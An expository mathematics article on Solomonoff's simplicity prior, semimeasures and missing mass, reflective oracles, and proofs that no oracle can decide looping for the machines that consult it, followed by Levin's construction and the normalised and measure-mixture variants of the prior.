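# The halting problem in simplicity priors and reflective oracles

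## Programs, oracles and priors over bitstrings

A simplicity prior is a probability distribution over strings of bits, defined by drawing a computer program at random, with short programs likelier than long ones, and running it. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964 as an ideal form of prediction. Every program is a hypothesis about the source of a sequence, and each further bit of the sequence eliminates the programs that would have printed something else. But some programs print a few bits and then nothing more, so they don't predict a next bit. Ideally, we would identify and discard these programs before running them, but Alan Turing's halting problem rules out any general test for ordinary programs. Fallenstein (2015) ran into the same obstacle in *Multibit reflective oracles* with programs that can consult an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions. No oracle can provide the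 test for the programs that consult it.

### Machines and what they print

The programs in question run on Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory, whose output tape only moves forward. A machine can write a 0 or a 1 on that tape but can never go back and erase it, so whatever has appeared so far stays at the front of the final output. Such a machine can meet one of three fates. It may go on printing for ever, and then its output is an infinite string. It may halt after finitely many bits. Or it may *loop*, which here means running for ever without printing anything further. (A program that prints 0101... without end contains a loop in the programmer's sense, but it does not loop in this one. Nor does a looping machine have to go round in circles: it may be searching for a counterexample to a true theorem.)

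For a prior over infinite strings, halting and looping cause the same problem, since both leave the output unfinished. When a machine halts, an observer can see that it has stopped and could fill in the rest of its output with zeros. But an observer can't tell that a machine is looping just by watching it, because even after a million steps without output it could still be about to print.

A *probabilistic machine* can also flip fair coins. The literature on universal priors mostly supplies the flips as random bits on an input tape. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) use a *monotone machine*, which has a one-way, read-only input tape and a one-way output tape, and feed it coin flips as input. Troiani and Murfet (2026) do the same in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* but leave out the blank symbol, so every cell of the input tape holds a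 usable random bit and reading the next cell is equivalent to flipping a coin. The machine's behaviour can now depend on the flips. For example, a machine that flips a coin, then prints 1s for ever on heads and loops on tails, does each with probability 1/2.

An *oracle machine* is a probabilistic machine with an additional instruction that lets it ask an oracle a question and receive 0 or 1. The notes for Dartmouth's *Math 29* (2022) distinguish an oracle machine from a run of it. The machine is a finite piece of code that leaves the oracle's answers unspecified, and a run requires a particular oracle to supply them. The same code $M$ may therefore print forever with one oracle and loop with another, so $M^O$ denotes $M$ running with oracle $O$.

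In the Dartmouth course, each question has one fixed answer. The oracles that matter here may answer at random, and *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) assumes that separate calls are independent, even two calls with the same question. A machine that repeats a question can therefore get a different answer. Listing the probability of the answer 1 for each question describes such an oracle completely.

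Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that a program can have access to its own source code. The practical technique is called quining. The program carries a passage of text as data, and its instructions rebuild the full source by writing that text out twice, once as instructions and once as quoted data. A machine can then give its own code to an oracle and ask about itself.

### From programs to probabilities

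Write $P(x)$ for the probability that a machine's output begins with the finite string $x$, and $\epsilon$ for the empty string. If the machine is certain to print for ever, then $P$ is a *measure*: $P(\epsilon)=1$ and

$$P(x) = P(x0) + P(x1),$$

because an output that begins with $x$ has to continue with a 0 or a 1. If the machine may stop printing, $P$ is only a *semimeasure*, which satisfies the weaker conditions $P(\epsilon)\le 1$ and $P(x) \ge P(x0)+P(x1)$. The shortfall $P(x)-P(x0)-P(x1)$ is the missing mass at $x$. As Wood and colleagues observe for Solomonoff's prior, it measures the programs that output $x$ and no more.

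Three programs are enough to see this happen. Program A has weight 1/2 and prints 010101... for ever. Program B has weight 1/4, prints 01 and then loops. Program C has weight 1/4 and prints 111... for ever. (If the codes of the three were 0, 10 and 11, fair coin flips would select them with exactly these weights.)

| Prefix | Programs whose output begins with it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B | 3/4 |
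| 1 | C | 1/4 |
| 01 | A, B | 3/4 |
| 010 | A | 1/2 |
| 011 | none | 0 |
| 111 | C | 1/4 |

The prefix 01 has probability 3/4, but its extensions 010 and 011 have probabilities 1/2 and 0. The missing 1/4 is the weight of program B, which prints 01 and then loops without printing another bit. After 01, the next bit is therefore 0 with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 and 1 with probability 0, and the remaining 1/3 is assigned to neither. Anyone who knew that B loops could have removed it at the start and rescaled A to 2/3 and C to 1/3, so that the probabilities of each prefix's extensions summed to that of the prefix. This is easy for three programs whose behaviour is known, but doing it for all programs would require a general test for whether a program loops, and no such test exists.

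Solomonoff's own prior does use all programs. It rests on a *universal* machine $U$, which reads the code $\langle T\rangle$ of any monotone machine $T$ from its input tape and then behaves as $T$ would on the rest of the tape. In the notation of Troiani and Murfet, the probability of $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ and the sum runs over minimal programs, meaning those that $U$ has read exactly to the end at the step when it prints the last bit of $x$. The factor $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is simply the chance that coin flips spell out $p$. No minimal program for $x$ is the beginning of another, so these are mutually exclusive events and the sum cannot exceed 1.

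Such a prior is useful because of *dominance*. A prior $P$ dominates a hypothesis $Q$ if there is a constant $c>0$ with $P(x)\ge c\,Q(x)$ for every string $x$. In the example, the constants are the weights, so the prior gives every prefix of 111... at least a quarter of the probability that program C gives it. Solomonoff's $M$ dominates the output distribution of every monotone machine $T$ with $c = 2^{-\ell(\langle T\rangle)}$, because the first coin flips spell $\langle T\rangle$ with that probability, and $U$ then simulates $T$ on fresh coin flips.

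Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, reads this as a bound on error. On a string of any length, the logarithmic loss of the universal prior exceeds that of $T$ by at most the number of bits needed to specify $T$. Giving every string positive probability is not enough to guarantee this bound. Young's counterexample is the machine that copies its coin flips to the output, which gives a run of $n$ zeros probability $2^{-n}$. A machine that prints only zeros gives it probability 1, and no fixed $c$ covers that difference for all $n$.

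### Three grades of computability

None of this establishes whether a program can compute these probabilities. Functions can be graded by how well a program can approximate a value $f(x)$ when given more and more time, with $k$ counting the stages. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) defines the grades as follows.

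- A function $f$ is *estimable* if some program comes within $1/k$ of $f(x)$ for whatever $k$ one names in advance.
- It is *lower semicomputable* if some program produces values that rise towards $f(x)$ as $k$ grows. The values never overshoot, but nothing indicates how far they still have to go.
- It is *limit-computable* if some program's guesses converge to $f(x)$, perhaps moving up and down on the way. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, compare such a program to an anytime algorithm: one can stop it whenever one likes and take the current answer, which will be close if the program has run long enough, but one does not know how long that is.

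Every estimable function is lower semicomputable, because subtracting $1/k$ from the $k$-th estimate and keeping the largest value so far gives lower bounds that converge to the function's value. Every lower semicomputable function is limit-computable.

A simplicity prior belongs to the middle grade. We can approximate the probability of $x$ from below by running more and more programs for more and more steps and adding up the weights of those that have already printed $x$. This total never decreases. In the three-program example, it settles at 1/2 for the prefix 010, but an observer who doesn't know that B loops can never rule out a later jump to 3/4.

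Missing mass is what keeps the uncertainty open. If a lower semicomputable prior were a measure, the probabilities of all strings of a given length would add up to 1, and lower bounds on the other strings would yield an upper bound on $x$. Squeezing from both sides would make the prior estimable. Solomonoff's $M$ does not permit this: it is lower semicomputable but neither computable nor a measure, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) records. (AIXI is an idealised decision-maker built on Solomonoff's prior.)

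### Reflective oracles

Solomonoff's predictor has a guarantee only for computable environments. The predictor itself is not computable, so the guarantee does not apply when the environment contains another such predictor, as jessicata (2015) explains in *Forum Digest*. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) wanted predictors that can model others as powerful as themselves. A halting oracle is not enough for this because it can decide halting only for machines that have no halting oracle.

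Their slides first try a simple repair, an oracle that reports the bit a machine returns and may give either answer if the machine loops. This fails for a machine that queries the oracle about its own output and returns the opposite bit. That machine halts, so the oracle's freedom to give either answer for looping machines doesn't help. The repair works if machines instead query the oracle about probabilities and the oracle can randomise its answers.

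In the version that has become standard, a machine $T$ receives the string $x$ seen so far and returns one further bit, or never returns anything. Write $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ and $\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)$ for the probabilities of the two bits when $T$ runs with oracle $O$. (Multiplying such conditional probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string.) A question to the oracle is a triple $(T,x,p)$ with $p$ a rational number between 0 and 1, and it asks roughly whether $T$ returns 1 with probability greater than $p$. By the definition of Leike and colleagues, $O$ is *reflective* if for every such triple

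1. $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x) > p$ implies that $O$ answers 1 with certainty, and
2. $\lambda_T^O(0\mid x) > 1-p$ implies that $O$ answers 0 with certainty.

(Fallenstein's post uses the opposite coding, where 1 means the threshold is above the probability.) $T$ may also consult $O$, so the conditions on the oracle's answers depend partly on those answers. Fallenstein uses a fixed-point argument to prove that there are oracles satisfying all the conditions at once.

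The second condition uses the probability of the bit 0 because it is equivalent to "the probability of 1 is less than $p$" only for a machine that always returns a bit. For such a machine, the conditions leave the oracle's answer open only when $p$ is exactly the probability of a 1. If $T$ may never return anything, the answer is open for every $p$ from $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ up to $1-\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)$, and the width of that range is the probability that $T$ returns nothing.

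For example, let $T$ draw one of the three programs at random, redraw if the program's first two output bits are not 01, and otherwise wait for its third bit and return it. On input 01, $T$ returns 0 with probability 2/3, never returns 1, and waits forever on program B with probability 1/3. A reflective oracle must answer 0 for every threshold above 1/3. For thresholds from 0 to 1/3, it may answer 0, answer 1 or toss a coin with any bias.

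### The liar machine

The machine that defeated the simpler oracle is a good test case. Let $L$ be the machine that obtains its own source code, queries the oracle on $(L,\epsilon,1/2)$ to find out whether it is more likely to return 1 than 0, and then returns 1 if the answer is 0 and 0 if the answer is 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $a$, then $L$ returns 1 with probability $1-a$ and 0 with probability $a$.

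Suppose $a<1/2$. Then $L$ returns 1 with probability above 1/2, so condition 1 requires the oracle to answer 1 with certainty. This means $a=1$, a contradiction. Suppose instead that $a>1/2$. Then $L$ returns 0 with probability above 1/2, so condition 2 requires the answer 0 and $a=0$, also a contradiction. The only remaining case is $a=1/2$, where $L$ returns each bit half the time, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random. As Leike and colleagues point out, every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question 0 or 1 with equal probability, although the definition doesn't state this requirement.

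The same reasoning applies if the machine queries the oracle about a threshold $p$ other than 1/2. It gives $a = 1-p$, so the machine returns 1 with probability exactly $p$. In all these cases the machine halts on every run, so the oracle's freedom over machines that return nothing is irrelevant. Its freedom to randomize when the probability exactly equals the threshold is enough to avoid the paradox.

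## Why no oracle can decide looping for the machines that consult it

Random answers let a reflective oracle handle the liar machine, but they don't get a loop-testing oracle past the halting problem. The two cases differ because an observer sees printing when it happens but never sees looping happen.

### Turing's unfinished programs

The obstacle goes back to Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the word "halt" doesn't occur in Turing's paper, although textbooks usually cite it for the halting theorem. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the binary digits of a real number. He called a machine *circular* if it prints only finitely many digits and *circle-free* if it prints infinitely many. The circular machines are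 exactly the programs one would like to remove from a simplicity prior.

Turing proved that no program can decide which programs are circle-free, meaning that they print digits for ever. If one could, it could be used to go through all programs in order and keep the circle-free ones, giving a list $p_1, p_2, p_3, \dots$ Another program could then print, as its $n$-th digit, the opposite of the $n$-th digit of $p_n$. This program would print for ever, so it would be on the list, say as $p_k$. But then its $k$-th digit would be the opposite of itself, which is a contradiction.

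The halting version came later. Hamkins and Nenu trace the familiar argument to a 1952 textbook by Kleene and the name "halting problem" to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. The argument supposes that some program can decide whether any given program halts on any given input. Another program $q$ could then use it as a subroutine to check whether an input program $p$ halts when given its own code. If $p$ halts, $q$ runs forever, and if not, $q$ halts. When given its own code, $q$ would therefore halt if and only if it doesn't halt, so the deciding program can't exist.

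Deciding whether a program is circle-free is strictly harder than deciding whether it halts, and even a halting oracle would not solve it. A finite run is enough to establish that a program halts, whereas a circle-free program has to reach its $n$-th digit for every $n$. But one version of Turing's problem, whether a program will print another digit after a given time $t$, is exactly as hard as halting. To answer it with a halting test, we can modify the program so that it halts as soon as it prints a digit after $t$, then test whether the modified program halts.

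A program can recognise when a deterministic machine returns to an earlier configuration, so the hard cases are the machines that run forever without repeating a configuration.

### Giving the machines an oracle

If no program can perform the test, one could assume an oracle that does. Turing did something very close to this in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He imagined machines that could consult an oracle, and he specified nothing about its nature except that it could not be a machine. The oracle decides statements of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that...", where a program can check the remaining condition. "This machine prints infinitely many digits" is such a statement when the machine is an ordinary one, so Turing's oracle could already identify the ordinary programs that never stop printing.

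He then used the argument from 1936 to prove that no machine with this oracle can identify which machines with the oracle are circle-free. If one could, it could list the circle-free machines and print, as its nth digit, the opposite of the nth digit printed by the nth machine on the list. Since it would itself be an oracle machine that prints for ever, it would appear on its own list, but its output would differ from that of every machine there, which is a contradiction.

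The MIT lecture *Oracles and Self-Reference* gives the proof for halting. Suppose a machine $H$ with a halting oracle can decide, for every machine with a halting oracle, whether it halts on a given input. Let $G$ take a machine's code $X$ as input and run $H$ to decide whether $X$ halts when given $X$. If $H$ accepts, $G$ loops, and otherwise $G$ halts. Given its own code, $G$ halts exactly if $H$ concludes that it doesn't, so no such $H$ exists. The proof requires $G$ and $H$ to have the same oracle so that $G$ can run $H$, but it works for any oracle.

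The same argument works for every oracle, which gives an infinite sequence of halting problems. The first is halting for ordinary programs, the second is halting for machines with an oracle for the first, and so on. A machine with an oracle for one of these problems can solve that problem but not the next, which is halting for machines of its own kind. Fallenstein (2014), in *Topological truth predicates*, describes this as the usual way to avoid diagonalisation, with the oracle restricted to questions about worlds that contain no oracles or only weaker ones.

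No single oracle can avoid the ladder by correctly answering whether the machines that consult it halt. If an oracle could do this, one of those machines could decide halting for all the others by passing each question on to the oracle, which the proof rules out.

### A machine that asks about itself

Fallenstein compresses the argument into one machine and one question. Let $D$, the diagonal machine, do the following.

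1. Obtain its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows.
2. Ask the oracle whether $D$ loops.
3. Halt if the answer is yes. Loop if the answer is no.

If the oracle answers yes, $D$ halts and the answer is wrong. If it answers no, $D$ loops and the answer is wrong again. (We could also let $D$ print zeros for ever instead of halting. Then one answer leads to an infinite string and the other to no output at all, which is the distinction a prior over infinite strings needs.)

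This assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. The liar machine also defeats any such oracle, and a fair coin solved that problem. Fallenstein's post doesn't work out whether a coin would help here. The derivation is short but depends on what it means to "decide looping" for a machine that loops on only some runs. There are two natural rules, and for both, let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes to the question.

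### Case 1: any chance of looping counts

To stop a prior from losing probability, we would want to reject every program that has any chance of looping. This suggests an oracle that answers yes with certainty if the machine loops with positive probability, and no with certainty otherwise.

The machine $D$ loops exactly when it receives the answer no, so it loops with probability $1-q$.

- Suppose $q<1$. Then $D$ loops with positive probability, so the rule requires $q=1$, a contradiction.
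- Suppose $q=1$. Then $D$ never loops, so the rule requires $q=0$, also a contradiction.

Randomising does not help, because the rule fixes the oracle's answer for every machine, whether its chance of looping is positive or zero. A reflective oracle can randomise its answer about the liar machine only because its definition leaves the answer open when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the query.

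### Case 2: a threshold

Suppose the loop-testing oracle has the same freedom. We ask it whether a machine loops with probability greater than $p$, a fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1. The oracle must answer yes with certainty if the looping probability is above $p$ and no with certainty if it is below $p$. If the looping probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random with any bias.

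Random answers do allow the oracle to answer consistently about $D$. If $D$ asks the threshold question about itself, it still loops with probability $1-q$. If $1-q>p$, the rule requires $q=1$, but then $D$ never loops. If $1-q<p$, the rule requires $q=0$, but then $D$ always loops. The value $q=1-p$ is consistent, because $D$ then loops with probability exactly $p$, where the rule leaves the oracle free to randomize. However, success on $D$ does not show that random answers solve the problem for every machine.

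A different machine, the *retry machine* $R$, shows that they haven't. $R$ obtains its own code and asks the oracle whether $R$ loops with probability greater than $p$. It repeats the question until the answer is yes, then halts without having printed anything. We assume, as in the definition of these oracles, that the answers to repeated calls are independent.

- Suppose $q>0$. The chance that the first $n$ answers are all no is $(1-q)^n$, which tends to 0, so $R$ halts with probability 1. Its looping probability is 0, which is below $p$. The rule therefore requires the answer no with certainty, so $q=0$, a contradiction.
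- Suppose $q=0$. Then $R$ never receives a yes and loops with certainty. Its looping probability is 1, which is above $p$, so the rule requires $q=1$, again a contradiction.

No value of $q$ is left, so no oracle satisfies the rule.

| Chance $q$ of the answer yes | $D$ loops with probability | $R$ loops with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

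As $q$ rises from 0 to 1, the looping probability of $D$ falls steadily and passes $p$ on the way. The looping probability of $R$ is 1 when $q = 0$ and 0 for every larger $q$, and it never equals $p$. Even a weaker oracle would fail on $R$ if it only had to identify which machines loop with probability 1 and which loop with probability 0, and could answer anything about the rest, because $R$ always loops with probability 1 or 0.

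This argument assumes that the oracle's answers to a repeated question are independent. If the oracle instead tossed its coin only once per question and repeated the result for the rest of the run, $R$ would halt if its first answer was yes and loop otherwise, just like $D$, and $q=1-p$ would be consistent. But such an oracle still fails if its answers to *different* questions are independent. Take an infinite sequence of machines $R_1, R_2, \dots$, where $R_n$ asks the threshold question once about each later machine in turn and halts at the first yes. Let $L_n$ be the probability that $R_n$ loops, which is the probability that all these answers are no.

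- $L_n$ never decreases as $n$ grows, because later machines need fewer noes in order to loop. If some $L_n$ were above $p$, the later ones would be too. The oracle would have to answer yes about all of them, and $R_n$ would halt. So every $L_n$ is at most $p$.
- By independence, $L_n$ is the product of the chances of a no for each machine after $R_n$. If this infinite product were positive for some $n$, then dropping more and more of its first factors would bring it arbitrarily close to 1, and hence above $p$. So every $L_n$ is 0.
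- But then the oracle must answer no about every machine, and they all loop, so every $L_n$ is 1.

(This adapts Yablo's paradox, an infinite queue of sentences, each of which denies all the later ones.)

No oracle can decide looping even if it only has to be right with probability 2/3 whenever the looping probability differs from $p$, but showing this takes a different machine from $R$. If an oracle answered yes about $R$ with probability 0.01, $R$ would halt after about a hundred calls on average, and the oracle would be right about $R$ 99 per cent of the time. The machine that defeats such oracles queries them about itself in rounds, with $K\cdot 8^n$ calls in round $n$, and halts after any round in which the share of yes answers exceeds $1/2+2^{-n}$.

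If $q\le 1/2$, Hoeffding's inequality (a bound on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value) limits the chance of halting in round $n$ to $e^{-2K\cdot 2^n}$. For a large enough constant $K$, these chances add up to less than $1-p$, so the machine loops with probability above $p$, and $q$ should have been at least 2/3. If $q>1/2$, the margin $2^{-n}$ eventually becomes small compared with $q-1/2$, so the machine halts with probability 1, and $q$ should have been at most 1/3. The oracle is therefore wrong about this machine in both cases, even though it is allowed to make some mistakes.

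### Why printing is different from looping

A general condition that Fallenstein gave in 2014 explains why the same freedom works for questions about output. The oracle receives two statements about its own answer probabilities that cannot both be true. It must pick out the true one, and it may give any answer if neither is true. Such an oracle exists if each statement is true on an *open* set, meaning that whenever the statement holds, finitely many of the probabilities are enough to make it true, and it stays true if those change by a small enough amount.

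The statement "$R$ loops with probability less than $p$" passes this test because it is true whenever $q>0$, and a small enough change to a positive $q$ leaves it positive. The statement "$R$ loops with probability greater than $p$" fails because it is true only at $q=0$, so even the slightest increase in $q$ makes it false.

In its first $T$ steps, a machine can make only finitely many oracle queries, and the probability that it has returned 1 by then depends continuously on the answer probabilities for those queries. If that probability exceeds a threshold, it still does after any small enough change in the answer probabilities. The same holds for returning 0. Both conditions in the definition of a reflective oracle require a probability of this kind to exceed a threshold, one for returning 1 and the other for returning 0. The argument does not extend to looping, because there is no step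 $T$ by which a machine has looped.

The existence proof by Fallenstein and colleagues shows where this matters. It requires that correct answers remain correct in the limit. Take a sequence of oracles that converges to some limiting oracle, and suppose that the correct answers about them converge as well. Then the limiting answers must be correct about the limiting oracle. For $R$ they aren't. If $q$ takes the values 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the correct answer is no every time, but at the limit $q=0$ the correct answer is yes. (A reflective oracle has no trouble with a retry machine, because its questions concern the bit returned.)

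### The thresholds 0 and 1

The proof for $R$ uses $p>0$ in one half and $p<1$ in the other. If $p=0$ or $p=1$, the contradiction disappears, but the rule is no longer useful.

With $p=0$, the oracle must answer yes about every machine that has a positive chance of looping, and it may answer either way about the rest. Only the second part differs from case 1. An oracle that always answers yes satisfies this rule, even though $D$ then always halts and $R$ halts after one call. A yes therefore doesn't show that a machine can loop. A no would show that the machine almost surely doesn't loop, but the rule never requires a no, even about a program that plainly prints forever.

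With $p=1$, the oracle never has to answer yes, because no looping probability exceeds 1, so it can answer no to every question. $R$ then keeps asking forever, which makes its looping probability exactly 1, where the rule permits any answer. Only a yes would prove anything about a program, so a prior that rejected programs only after a yes might never reject any.

### Programs that cannot consult the oracle

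All these machines work by asking the oracle about themselves or about one another. An ordinary program can't do that. Whether it halts is a fixed fact, and a list of all such facts is a perfectly consistent oracle, although no program can compute it. Nothing above rules out a halting oracle for ordinary programs, or Turing's stronger oracle of 1939, which could remove from a simplicity prior every ordinary program that stops printing. (Whether a *reflective* oracle can decide halting for ordinary programs is a separate question, and needs a separate proof.)

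But a predictor that uses such an oracle to remove looping programs from its hypotheses is itself an oracle machine, so it isn't among the programs it has tested. If we add it and others like it to the hypotheses, we need a looping test for machines with that oracle. Only a stronger oracle can supply that test, and the predictor that uses the stronger oracle is again missing from its own hypotheses.

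The proof also depends on asking what a machine does with the oracle actually in use. Whether $D$ avoids looping under *every* possible oracle is a different question, and the answer is no regardless of which oracle is in use, because $D$ loops with an oracle that always answers no.

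## How Solomonoff's prior handles programs that stop printing

Solomonoff's prior needs no test for looping because it never removes a program. A program that stops printing still contributes its weight to the strings it has already printed, but adds nothing to longer ones. The prior is therefore only a semimeasure, and most of its variants are attempts to recover the probability lost this way.

Solomonoff's 1964 paper proposed several models of prediction. One was a mixture over all computable measures, which, as he noted, is not computable. Others used a different idea, but he did not present them with full rigor. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) credits the exact framework to Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, who published it in 1970 and 1971. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) says that Levin also fixed a flaw in Solomonoff's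 definition.

### Adding up programs without testing them

The following procedure approximates $M(x)$, the sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over the minimal programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, from below.

1. At stage $k$, run the universal machine $U$ for $k$ steps on every input of at most $k$ bits.
2. Whenever $U$ has printed $x$ and had read exactly the input $p$ when it printed the last bit, add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to the total for $x$, unless an earlier stage already did so.
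3. Go on to stage $k+1$.

Each stage runs $U$ on finitely many inputs for finitely many steps, so a looping program can't stall the procedure. Every program that prints $x$ does so after some finite time, so the procedure eventually adds its weight to the total. It never has to subtract that weight, because $U$ can't erase its output and a program that has printed $x$ still counts for $x$ whatever it does afterwards.

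In the three-program example, the procedure never establishes that B loops. It just never adds B's weight to the total for 010.

$M$ is therefore only a semimeasure, and it loses some probability after every string $x$, because some program prints $x$ and then stops.

If a program can print a sequence, the missing mass has little effect on predicting that sequence in the long run. Suppose a program of length $\ell$ prints the infinite string $z$. Then $M$ gives every prefix of $z$ a probability of at least $2^{-\ell}$. This probability is the product of the conditional probabilities that $M$ gives to the successive bits of $z$, so those conditional probabilities must tend to 1, or the product would fall to 0. The remaining probability at each step is split between the wrong bit and the missing mass, so both tend to 0. $M$ can give the correct bit a probability below 1/2 at most $\ell$ times,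 because each time the product falls by more than half.

### Why nobody can list the computable measures

We could try to avoid the missing mass by admitting only computable measures as hypotheses. There are countably many, so each could have a positive weight. We could build the prior without deciding which programs define measures if we had a list $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ containing every computable measure, and one program that estimates $\mu_i(x)$ to any requested precision for every $i$ and $x$.

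Even this is impossible. Suppose there were such a list.

1. Let $\xi(x)=\sum_i 2^{-i}\mu_i(x)$. The terms after the $n$-th add up to at most $2^{-n}$, so a program can estimate $\xi(x)$ to any precision.
2. Build a sequence $z$ bit by bit. At each position, estimate the probabilities that $\xi$ gives to 0 and to 1 as the next bit, each to within 0.05, and append the bit with the lower estimate. Its true probability is at most 0.6. (The fair-coin measure is on the list, so $\xi$ is never zero and these conditional probabilities exist.)
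3. A program can carry out step 2, so $z$ is computable, and so is the measure that gives $z$ probability 1. This measure must be on the list, say as $\mu_j$. Then $\xi$ gives every prefix of $z$ a probability of at least $2^{-j}$.
4. By step 2, however, $\xi$ gives the first $n$ bits of $z$ a probability of at most $0.6^n$, which tends to 0. If $j$ were 10, the contradiction would appear at the 14th bit.

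Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal formal method of induction. Steps 2 to 4 assume only that a program can estimate $\xi$, so they prove more than the absence of a list. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) states the general result that no estimable semimeasure dominates all computable measures. Any prior that does dominate them must therefore be incomputable to some degree, however one defines the prior.

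The argument doesn't refute $M$, because step 2 fails. A program can't compute from lower bounds alone which of two bits has the lower probability under $M$, so the sequence $z$ built against $M$ need not be computable.

Sterkenburg compares this with ordinary functions. No program can list the functions $f_1,f_2,\dots$ that return a value on every input, because $g(i)=f_i(i)+1$ would be such a function and would differ from every entry. But a program can list *all* programs, including those that sometimes return nothing. The program for $g$ is then at some position $j$ on the list, which causes no contradiction because it never returns a value on input $j$. Levin's semimeasures are the analogue for probabilities.

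### Levin's list

Levin proved that one program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with repetitions. To make such a list, we interpret every program's output as a series of lower bounds of the form "the probability of $x$ is at least $q$", where $q$ is a rational number. Most programs output inconsistent bounds, or none, and nobody can identify these programs in advance, so the construction trims the bounds as they arrive.

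For each program, we keep a table of lower bounds that starts at 0 for every string. When the program makes a claim, we do the following.

1. Raise the entry for $x$ to $q$ if it is lower.
2. Go through the prefixes of $x$ from the longest to the shortest. Wherever the entry for a prefix $y$ is less than the sum of the entries for $y0$ and $y1$, raise it to that sum.
3. If the entry for the empty string would now exceed 1, reject the claim and restore the previous table.

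For example, suppose a program first outputs a lower bound of 1/2 on the probability of 01. The entries for 01, 0 and the empty string all rise to 1/2. If the program then outputs a lower bound of 3/4 for 00, the entry for 0 would have to rise to 5/4, which is more than 1, so the construction rejects the second bound.

The table satisfies the semimeasure inequality after every claim, and so do the values it approaches. If the program's claims describe a semimeasure $\nu$, step 2 never raises an entry above its true value, because $\nu$ satisfies the inequality. The construction therefore rejects no claims, and the table converges to $\nu$. If the program loops after a few claims, its table stops changing and is still a semimeasure. The list therefore contains exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and no step tests for halting or looping.

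A weighted sum over this list dominates every entry. We can approximate the sum from below by updating all the tables in parallel, so it is lower semicomputable and is itself on the list. No computable measure dominates all computable measures in this way. Sterkenburg reports a theorem that sums over Levin's list and sums over programs yield exactly the same set of priors when we consider all admissible weights and universal machines.

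### Keeping the semimeasure

One response to the missing mass is not to redistribute it. Some writers interpret it as the probability that the sequence, or even the universe, ends. Sterkenburg objects that the framework is supposed to be universal because the bits can encode anything, so they could also encode the end of the sequence. On this view, the semimeasure is mainly a formal device for getting a class with a universal member.

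A predictor also needs conditional probabilities, which are harder to compute than $M$ itself. The probability of 0 after 01 is $M(010)/M(01)$, and lower bounds on both numbers give no bound on their quotient. In the three-program example, if A prints 010 before B prints anything, the first estimate is (1/2)/(1/2) = 1, and it falls to 2/3 when B prints 01. If B prints first, the estimate starts at 0 and rises to 2/3. The estimates converge, so the conditional probabilities are limit-computable, but the estimates can rise or fall before they converge.

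No method can approximate $M$'s conditional probabilities from below. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Sterkenburg. If a program could do it, a second program could write 1s until the first established that $M$ gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, then write a 0 instead, and repeat this for ever. Each run of 1s ends, because a sequence that continued with 1s for ever would be computable, and $M$ learns to predict every computable sequence. The whole sequence is therefore computable, so $M$ should learn to predict it too. But $M$ gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, which is a contradiction.

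### Normalising

Solomonoff's own repair divides the missing mass between the two possible next bits in proportion to the probabilities they already have. It sets $M_{\text{norm}}(\epsilon)=1$ and, for each next bit $a$,

$$M_{\text{norm}}(xa)=M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}.$$

In the three-program example, the probability of 0 after 01 rises from 2/3 to (1/2)/(1/2 + 0) = 1. This prediction is right because A is the only program that prints a third bit after 01.

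Normalisation gives A's output a probability of 3/4 and C's 1/4, whereas removing B and rescaling would give 2/3 and 1/3. The formula transfers all of B's weight to A because A is the only other program whose output begins with 01. So a looping program still affects the predictions for the bits it prints.

$M_{\text{norm}}$ is at least as large as $M$ on every string, so it keeps $M$'s dominance. It is limit-computable but not lower semicomputable. If it were lower semicomputable, it would be estimable, because it is a measure, and Hutter's theorem rules out an estimable prior that dominates all computable measures. This makes the probabilities of whole strings harder to compute than under $M$, but not the predictions, because the conditional probabilities of $M$ were already only limit-computable. Normalising can also improve the predictions. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*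 (Kusum, 2026) cites a result that $M$ can fail to learn a simple rule about only some of the bits, while $M_{\text{norm}}$ learns all such computable rules.

### Counting only programs that print for ever

The *measure mixture* does remove looping and halting programs. *On the Computability of AIXI* cites a 1983 work by Péter Gács for it. Its definition is

$$\overline{M}(x)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\sum_{|y|=n}M(xy).$$

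A program that prints only finitely many bits contributes nothing once $xy$ is longer than its output, so it disappears in the limit. In the example, the empty string keeps the weights of A and C, which total 3/4. Multiplying by 4/3 gives A 2/3 and C 1/3, the same result as removing B by hand. Normalising $\overline{M}$ always takes a single constant, because the mixture loses no further probability after the start.

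The definition does not explicitly test for looping, but the limit does so implicitly. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that $\overline{M}$ is not even limit-computable for some universal machines. Their construction works for a class of problems, and Turing's circle-free problem is the natural choice here.

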